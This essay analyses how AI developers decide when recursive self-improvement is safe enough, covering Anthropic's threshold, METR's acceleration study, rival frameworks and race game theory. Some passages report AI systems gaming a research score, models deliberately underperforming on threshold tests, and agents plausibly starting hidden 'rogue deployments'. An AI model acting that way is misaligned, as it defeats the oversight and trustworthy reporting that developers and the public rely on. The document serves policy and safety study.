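Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious research on security, systematic assessments of its models' alignment, and risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. The plan does not require Anthropic to stop if the assessments turn out badly.

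Anthropic's policy also includes recommendations for the whole industry, which are stricter than its own plan. A developer should make "a strong argument" that neither outsiders nor its own staff, including its chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, deliberately or by accident, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. This second argument is the closest the policy comes to requiring a level of confidence that a model is benevolent, but a developer that can't show the model's goals are good can rely on monitoring or restrictions instead. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

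In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It now argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, although it concedes that this hasn't happened yet. Anthropic must therefore consider in its risk reports whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. The break-even rule uses the same comparison, but Anthropic gives no numbers, so readers can't tell how large a risk it would accept for a given benefit.

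### How low is "low"?

In its 2026 system cards and risk reports, Anthropic rates dangers with words such as "very low" and "low". British nuclear regulators use verbal categories too, but their "broadly acceptable" category begins at a yearly risk of one in a million. Anthropic's policy sets no such figure for the arguments it wants developers to make. A "low" risk might be one in 1,000 or 3 per cent. Only the lower figure would satisfy Aaronson's limit of 2 per cent, and both are at least 100,000 times Russell's limit.

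If a company moves its risk rating from "very low" to "low", readers learn that it thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has doubled or increased a hundredfold. They also can't add up the risks of successive models to check the total against a risk budget.

Agreement from outside reviewers has the same limitation. METR, a nonprofit, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. Its agreement carries some weight because METR saw the private version of Anthropic's report and much other unpublished data. But if METR means "below 1 per cent" by "low" and Anthropic means "below one in 10,000", METR has agreed only that the risks are below 1 per cent.

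Nobody can calculate these risks exactly, but Anthropic could still publish a range, such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 100." It would be claiming no more knowledge than if it honestly called the risks "low."

A reassuring rating can also rest on weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated replies to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked a possibility central to RSI, that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

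### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then examined the acceleration directly, with staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but was given free use of Anthropic's models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included test scores of unreleased models, figures on training computation and staffing, amounts of code written, and internal surveys.

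METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all its evidence together, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

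Outsiders couldn't have got this result from released models alone. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that the data on public models could also fit steady progress with a single jump when Mythos was released, but that the unreleased models make this explanation much harder to defend.

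The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement in messier work, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, further automation could make the present estimate too low.

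METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Its estimate that about 80 per cent was due to AI is much less certain, because other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's employees gave far more dramatic estimates in informal Slack polls, reporting that they worked up to 12 times as fast with the newest internal model. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

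According to Infobae, METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's. If a project's time is split evenly between writing code and waiting for experiments to run, AI that makes the coding 12 times as fast but doesn't shorten the waiting makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast. The polls are therefore consistent with a doubling but don't establish it.

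METR also looked for anything that would stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no significant bottleneck. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

### What readers were not allowed to see

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published study, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

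Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that they make the work harder to check. But he wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. The danger he describes is real, but the redactions also conveniently protect Anthropic's lead.

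Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it was allowed to publish only part of its argument, and that the full case for acceleration is stronger. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Without seeing the evidence, readers can't tell whether it would raise or lower their estimate. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let elected representatives see the evidence.

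### How Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold

Whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold in the summer depended on a tiny difference. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

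No measurement in this field can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The interval for METR's later estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, is more than 40 times as wide as the gap between those two numbers. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by 15 July, though METR found it plausible that the company had. After the October study, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed it.

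*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed in the prospectus for its public share sale. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true because the card assesses one model and the prospectus concerns a trend.

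It makes sense to let expectations count, because a benchmark score appears only after the research behind a model is finished. A company that waits for the scores to prove a doubling will act too late. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than test results, and the threshold now depends on the judgement of the company that faces the consequences. Anthropic's forecasts for future models are among the redacted material, and Zinner notes that the prospectus leaves out which models the company has in mind and how much acceleration it expects.

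### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can improve itself recursively through fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be an AI agent better than any human research scientist. Another would be if, for several months, OpenAI made improvements the size of a new model generation in a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

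A developer could meet Anthropic's definition, a doubling of the pace of progress, long before it met the speed test for OpenAI's higher level, a fivefold acceleration. In Anthropic's example, effective scale grows ninefold a year. At that rate, two years' progress in one would multiply effective scale by 81, and five years' progress in one would multiply it by about 59,000. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines.

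OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, the lower of the framework's two levels. At that level, the framework requires strong security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model. At "Critical", OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. This is a clearer promise to stop than anything in Anthropic's plan, although OpenAI itself would decide what is adequate.

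Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a principle closer to a confidence bar: AI progress should go as fast as confidence in its safety allows. Confidence is the right basis for setting the speed, but the principle needs a rule for turning confidence into speed and a decision about whose confidence counts. Read strictly, it means OpenAI should not take the step to full recursive self-improvement until it knows a safe way to do so, but a loose reading would let OpenAI keep approaching the step and expect to become confident enough along the way. The principle also favors optimists, since a research team that is easily convinced may go faster.

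A proposal from September 2026 would have developers make a safety case before a frontier training run, one meant to produce a more capable model than any so far. Most safety reviews happen after training and before release, which is too late if the training itself is the dangerous step, or if the company uses the new model internally to build the next one. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the safety case would have to rely on evidence about the previous model and the training method, together with a plan for monitoring the run and stopping it. If the new model gained abilities that the developers hadn't predicted, much of the safety case could fail.

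The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also distinguishes two levels. At the acceleration level, people have used a model to speed up AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. At the automation level, a model could do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for the automation level. It also wants a safety case showing that the risks are acceptable, for large internal uses of such models as well as for releases. It doesn't say what probability would be acceptable.

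| Company and level | What triggers it | What has to follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles with AI a substantial cause | Records, security research, alignment assessments and a risk report | Anthropic, with outside review of the report |
| OpenAI, High | AI works like a good assistant engineer for every researcher | Strong security | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group |
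| OpenAI, Critical | AI does research fully by itself, or progress is five times as fast | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration and automation | Progress is much faster because of AI, or AI could replace any research team | Stronger security and a safety case | Google's internal councils |

### Capability and safeguards in place of benevolence

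Suppose two companies build equally capable models, one with good goals and one that would seize power if it could. Both models would cross the same thresholds in the table, and both companies would then secure the weights and increase their monitoring. The rules would treat the two models alike, at least until someone examined their goals.

A sensible argument for this is that a company can measure a model's abilities better than its goals, and that safeguards such as restricted access and code review can protect people whatever those goals are. For example, a company can safely use a model that isn't benevolent if the model can't disable its monitors. Anthropic says the case that models won't commit sabotage may at first rely heavily on what they are unable to do. That might be enough while people still direct the work, as in weak recursion.

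But the argument that a model is unable to do serious harm gets weaker as the model becomes more capable, and self-improvement is meant to make it more capable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an investigation of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. If that is right, a company can no longer rely on inability alone. It has to show either that its monitoring would catch such a deployment or that its models wouldn't attempt one, and the second claim is about the models' goals.

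Anthropic wants evidence that models don't tend to deceive or sabotage, and OpenAI lists the alignment of a model's values among the claims that could support a safeguard. In both cases this evidence is one part of a larger argument, in which good monitoring can compensate for doubts about a model's values. No company has specified what percentage confidence it must have that a system is benevolent before letting it design its successor.

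Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Careful work can remove many risks from today's systems, as Mowshowitz accepts. A safety case would have to show whether it can do the same for a system much more capable than its makers, and "very small" is too vague a standard for judging when a safety case has shown this.

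### Companies that mark their own work

A company that decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold has obvious reasons to decide that it hasn't. The August report is a mild example, since "not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible but left a misleading impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", the core of its business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails. If that is right, the people who judge whether self-improvement is safe enough have a conflict of interest, because their employer has told investors that its business depends on self-improvement.

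A company selling shares has competing incentives, though, because it also wants to look fast and can face legal claims if it misleads investors about its risks. This may be why the 10 November determination appeared in a financial filing. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Another objection is that once crossing a threshold has consequences, a company has a reason to stay below it, which can bias its measurements even if it is honest. Anthropic's definition compares progress with what it would have been without AI, and nobody can observe that baseline. A slightly higher estimate of the baseline would turn an acceleration of 2.1 into 1.9. The company also has to choose which benchmarks to include, whether to count unreleased models, and how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 suggests how much such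 choices can matter even when the analysts have no stake in the answer. The problem may get worse, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Companies can also train models to stay below a threshold. If a company knew that a particular research test would trigger costly safeguards, it could leave similar tasks out of training. The model would then score lower on that test while being nearly as useful for research. A model that recognised the test might also do badly on purpose. Both are easier when one fixed test determines whether safeguards are required, which is a reason to prefer Anthropic's looser standard of "a strong argument". But a looser standard leaves more to the company's own judgement, and Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of a good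 risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

The usual answer is to bring in outsiders. METR, for example, found fault with the February report, calculated the 1.97 figure, and disclosed a doubling that Anthropic had not yet announced. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work. McCandlish called the study a good illustration of the case for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems. Anthropic has committed to having them. According to Mowshowitz, they are the only part of Amodei's plan for slowing AI development that the company will adopt on its own.

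An embedded evaluator could notice within days what METR took 11 weeks to establish, and would be less easily swayed by a report the company prepared for the evaluation. But embedded evaluators would still depend on the company for access. Anthropic withheld some information from METR because it was too sensitive, and had final say over what METR could publish. An evaluator who objects too often may also worry about not being invited back. Most importantly, METR could report that Anthropic had probably doubled its rate of progress, but it could not make the company act on that finding.

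Anthropic seems to accept this in principle. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. An auditor with that power would answer the complaint about self-grading much better than one who only writes reports. The auditor would still need a standard for "good enough", which the present policy doesn't supply.

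The companies still make the important decisions. In late November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed development of new models by six weeks, to January, and had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that the company will then extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. The delay is a real disadvantage for a company in a competitive market. Anthropic has not made public how much progress would satisfy it.

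### Letting AI produce the safety evidence

If AI doubles the speed of research, safety researchers will have half as long to study each model. Many of them hope that AI can also do the safety research. Models would design alignment methods, run experiments and perhaps write most of the safety case for their successors, while people check the results.

Anthropic tested part of this idea in an experiment it published in April 2026, with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as automated alignment researchers. Their task was to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed:

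score = (result − weak model's result)/(strong model's best result − weak model's result)

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The automated researchers worked for five more days, about 800 hours across all copies, and reached 0.97. Their work cost around $18,000.

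The success didn't carry over fully. On new tasks the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in programming, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system. Some of the automated researchers also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right, and told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore its teacher. Another, which had to predict whether pieces of code were correct, ran them instead. People caught these tricks because they understood the task well enough to see that something was wrong.

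Bowkis and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic about the wider plan. They argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Much of alignment research deals with questions that have no clear test of success, such as whether we can learn anything about a strong model from an experiment on a weak one. People judge answers to such questions poorly, so training a model on their judgements may teach it to give answers that sound right. Copies of one model would probably also make the same mistakes, so 50 of their studies could all depend on one bad assumption.

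Anthropic's experiment doesn't refute this, because its researchers chose a problem with a numerical score. It does show that AI can make very fast progress on such problems, which include some useful safety work, such as searching for security flaws and for inputs that make a model misbehave. But there is no such score for whether a successor is benevolent. If AI wrote the whole argument for a successor's benevolence, the board could be no more confident in that argument than people were in their ability to check its hardest steps. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence at this stage, and careful attention to the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of it.

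Developers can measure part of an automated researcher's reliability by training hidden bad goals into some small models, mixing these with normal ones, and checking whether the researcher finds them. By the rule of three, finding 300 planted faults in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of faults of that kind. It would also have to leave the normal models unflagged, since a researcher that flagged every model would find every planted fault. But a goal that arises by itself in a much more capable system might look nothing like the ones people know how to plant.

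## Conditions in place of a number, and the pressure of a race

While the AI companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, others have tried to set conditions such as scientific consensus or human approval. Conditions are easier to agree on than a number, but it's often unclear what would satisfy them, and if a company waits until they are met, a rival may go ahead first.

### A spreadsheet full of conditions

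In October 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, held an event largely about RSI. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a working group he joined there. Its leader wanted a list of specific, concrete and achievable conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. One person couldn't imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others were sceptical too, but agreed to try once they were assured that the exercise wasn't rigged. Over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions, several of which would probably have to hold at once.

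The conditions varied widely. One was to reduce the security holes in the world's computer systems. Another was to understand deeply how to align much more advanced AI with what is good for humanity and the world. A third was that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe by sending out space probes, and Conitzer doesn't think this was a joke.

He believes the lists differed so much because people imagined different results. RSI might stop after producing somewhat better AI. It might produce a far more powerful version of today's AI, which would easily hack computers and prove theorems but affect the physical world only through existing equipment. It might produce AI that runs robot factories and builds new ones, while still reasoning in ways people can follow. Or it might produce AI that understands the world through concepts we can't grasp. People might then be no more able to judge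 its plans than a dog is to judge whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey.

Better computer security would help against an AI that hacks, but would do little against one that people can't understand. Testers can check computer security, at least roughly, by trying to break in, but nobody has a test for whether people understand alignment deeply enough. The conditions that are easiest to check therefore protect people mainly against the less extreme outcomes.

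The outcome also affects how much confidence people need in advance. If they can follow an AI's reasoning, they might notice that its goals are bad while they can still object. If they can't, even a benevolent AI that wanted to consult them would get no useful answers, and they couldn't check whether it was still benevolent. Conitzer isn't sure that anyone has thought much about which outcome is likely. He notes that Anthropic's own essay on RSI seems to expect nothing so spectacular, since it says elections and long-term drug studies will take as long as they do now.

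A list of conditions still involves numbers, because somebody has to decide how sure people must be that each condition holds. If 20 conditions are all necessary and independent of each other, people who are 95 per cent sure of each one are only 36 per cent sure that they all hold.

### Whether ignorance rules out a number

Conitzer would like people to be able to think coherently about these outcomes before anyone goes ahead. As long as we don't understand the risks, he writes, "it is impossible to assert that RSI is safe". This would be too strict as a general rule about technology. Doctors gave anaesthetics for decades without a good theory of how they work, because they could count how many patients woke up. But strong recursion has no such record, so a claim that it is safe has to rest much more on understanding.

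Even so, his argument rules out only some numbers. Suppose someone thinks RSI has a 50 per cent chance of fizzling out, a 30 per cent chance of producing a more powerful version of today's AI, a 15 per cent chance of producing AI that acts independently in the physical world, and a 5 per cent chance of producing AI we can't understand. If the risk of catastrophe in these cases is 0, 1, 10 and 50 per cent respectively, the total risk is about 4 per cent. If the chance of AI we can't understand rises to 25 per cent and the chance of fizzling out falls to 30 per cent, the total risk is about 14 per cent.

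Nobody could defend these inputs in detail, but they show what a claim of safety has to include. If incomprehensible AI would cause a catastrophe half the time, the total risk can be below 1 per cent only if the chance of getting such AI is below 2 per cent. Someone who claims 99 per cent confidence needs a reason to think that such AI is very unlikely, or much less dangerous than this. Claiming that the risk is between 2 and 40 per cent requires far less understanding, and it's enough to stop anyone whose limit is 1 per cent. Ignorance therefore rules out confident low estimates, and also confident high ones, because being unable to say that RSI is safe is different from knowing that it is dangerous.

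Some people hope that having AI do the alignment research will make the outcome good, whatever form it takes. Conitzer thinks some help from AI is a good idea, but he points out that building an AI to do all further alignment work would be the last alignment work people did. He doubts they would do it well with so little idea of what they were preparing for.

### Scientific consensus and human approval

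The best-known public statement that sets conditions instead of a number is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be done "safely and controllably", and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. They include five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, among the signatories.

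The ban would cover self-improvement only if it led to superintelligence. Since a company can't know in advance how far strong recursion will go, a ban on superintelligence would probably have to apply before the process starts.

A survey could show whether scientists agree, and at present they don't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. It's harder to say what survey result would count as success. One possible test is that nine in ten researchers with no financial stake put the risk below 1 per cent, but that requires a number, which the statement leaves out. Mowshowitz writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed because he wants the risk to be "very low. Not zero". This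 is as vague as Anthropic's "low", and signatories with different limits might not discover that they disagree until a system's risk falls between those limits.

Consensus can also be mistaken, especially if thousands of scientists rely on the same few safety arguments.

The statement also doesn't specify whether "strong" public support means 51 or 80 per cent, or whether people in other countries count. Roussel and colleagues report polling in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but the polling doesn't show what evidence would persuade them that a system had met that condition.

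Scientists from China and the West proposed a different condition in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid any AI system able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban includes building new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies directly to RSI. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports 24 signatories. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* names Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao among them. The scientists also presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

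Human approval is easy to get if any human can give it. A manager at an AI company could approve a thousand changes with one click, without being at all sure that the system is benevolent. Conitzer worries that people will allow a process they no longer understand because the AI argues that the process is safe. He compares them to a bail judge who may hardly ever overrule a computer program that labels a defendant "high-risk". A company could test whether its reviewers catch problems by adding known faults to some proposed changes and counting how many of those changes they reject.

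Read literally, though, the condition is strict, because it concerns what a system is able to do. A company would have to show that its AI couldn't improve itself without help, even if the AI never tried to. Conitzer tested this ability informally by asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could. The AI trained one from scratch after a single request, and when he asked for improvements, it tried many and had some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, so it wouldn't have crossed the Beijing line. But Conitzer could give the AI much less computing power than an AI company could.

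The Beijing signatories want developers to show convincingly that they won't cross the line, for instance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A quantitative guarantee could include a number, but it would measure confidence that people remain in charge, not that the system has good goals. That may be enough, since people who remain in charge could correct bad goals when they found them.

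Campaigners have since begun to target RSI itself. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments in September to limit it, and in November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) criticised Anthropic by name. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* supports laws that would keep people in control of AI development "in actual fact", which is close to the Beijing condition. But it warns that broader limits would stop useful work in fields such as biomedicine and fail to account for the costs to economic growth and national security. A rule that requires meaningful approval for strong recursion but leaves ordinary AI assistance alone would answer much of this objection.

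### Asking everyone's permission

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a risky operation, but Häggström explains why it is difficult to ask the same of a company that risks everyone's life. If every person can veto a project, no large project will go ahead. Even if each of eight billion people had only a one in a billion chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be about 0.03 per cent. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that if some people can't opt out, it's wrong to call the arrangement informed consent.

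Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says neither condition holds now. Even an ideal election in the United States would include only about 4 per cent of the people at risk, and future generations can't vote.

Consent also can't replace an estimate of the risk, because voters need that estimate to make an informed choice. People who agree to a 1 per cent risk haven't agreed to a 20 per cent risk. If experts can offer only a wide range, voters should see the whole range.

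Delay can also harm people who didn't agree to it, such as patients who die of a disease that a benevolent AI could have cured. In medicine this objection would carry less weight, since a doctor needs permission to operate but not to refrain. The comparison with medicine is less clear for a whole society, which has to adopt some policy on AI. A fair vote would at least require telling voters about the harms of waiting as well as the risks of going ahead.

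### When two rivals can both hold back

Conitzer also asks what two companies or countries would do if each cared only about its own results. Each can start RSI or hold back. Starting it brings a benefit of 1 to whoever does so and expected damage of r to both. If both start it, the damage may add up, or the second project may add none.

| Who goes ahead | Your result if damage adds up | Your result if it doesn't |
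|---|---|---|
| Both of you | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Only you | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Only your rival | −r | −r |
| Neither of you | 0 | 0 |

Expected damage is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage it would do. If that damage would be 50 times as large as the benefit, then r, the ratio of expected damage to benefit, is 0.5 at a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, 1 at 2 per cent and 5 at 10 per cent.

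When damage adds up, going ahead changes your own result by 1 − r whatever your rival does, so you gain from it whenever r is below 1. But if you both go ahead, you each get 1 − 2r, which is negative if r is above 0.5. When r is between 0.5 and 1, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. At r = 0.75, for example, both sides go ahead and each loses 0.5.

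People often describe the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, although some participants at the FAR.AI event disagreed. If a catastrophe would do 50 times as much harm as the benefit would do good, the description fits only when the risk is between 1 and 2 per cent. Below that range both sides gain from going ahead, and above it self-interest alone should make each side hold back. A company that thinks the risk is 10 per cent and still goes ahead must expect a much greater benefit, or give the loss much less weight than the public does.

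If both projects would fail for the same reason or not at all, a second failure would add no damage. If your rival goes ahead, you then face the same damage whatever you do, so you gain by going ahead too. If your rival holds back, you gain by going ahead only if r is below 1. So when r is above 1, there are two equilibria, one where both sides hold back and one where both go ahead. In either one, neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

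Conitzer illustrates this with two neighbours who share a house and both like candles. The builders may have used materials so flammable that a candle in either flat would burn the whole house down. Someone who lived there alone would never take the risk. But if your neighbour lights candles every evening, giving up your own won't save the house, so you may as well light them. Two sensible people could therefore both keep lighting candles, even though neither thinks the candles are worth the danger.

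Conitzer finds this outcome crazy, and thinks people would reach it only by habit. Perhaps both neighbours used to light tiny candles that gave off little heat, and kept lighting candles when the shops began to sell only large ones. AI companies may likewise be used to everyone pressing ahead with less dangerous systems, and expect the same with RSI. The neighbours could avoid the fire by talking to each other, since both prefer an evening without candles to a serious risk of losing the house. He also warns that the story makes the risks of RSI seem better understood than they are.

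An agreement between the neighbours doesn't require complete trust, and it requires less as the danger grows. In this version of the game, you get 1 − r for certain if you go ahead, while if you hold back you lose r only if your rival goes ahead. Holding back is therefore better when the chance that your rival also holds back is greater than 1/r. At r = 1.5 you would have to be 67 per cent sure that your rival will hold back, but at r = 5 only 20 per cent sure.

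Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two versions. If two projects together did one and a half times the damage of one, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between two-thirds and 1, and would have both equilibria when r is between 1 and 2. If r is above 2, each side should hold back regardless of what its rival does.

### Does greater danger stop a race?

Tan (2025) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a greater danger won't deter anyone once a race is under way. In his model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would harm both sides equally whoever caused it. Each side assumes that its rival will keep racing, so the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of its decision. Likewise, if your neighbour in the flammable house is certain to light candles, you choose between 1 − r and −r, which differ by 1 however large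 r is.

Tan's conclusion therefore depends on the rival's decision already being fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this kind of assumption, arguing that racing makes a rival more likely to race. If so, holding back may also make the rival more likely to hold back, and the danger matters again. Tan suggests slowing a race by making developers legally liable for unsafe systems and by making the winner share the gains.

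A pause can also fail when one rival is ahead of the other. Roussel and colleagues model two countries that can pause or race, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. But in some cases the leader pauses while the country behind keeps racing, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but their model also includes cases in which a ban would fail.

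Rivals also influence how dangerous each project is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of n teams chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between them. At e = 1, a rival's success is worth 0 to the other teams, the same as a disaster.

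Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e/μ = 1/n

s = μ/(e × n)

If this is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The next table shows the resulting risk of disaster when μ is 2, which means ability can make twice as much difference as giving up all precautions.

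| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

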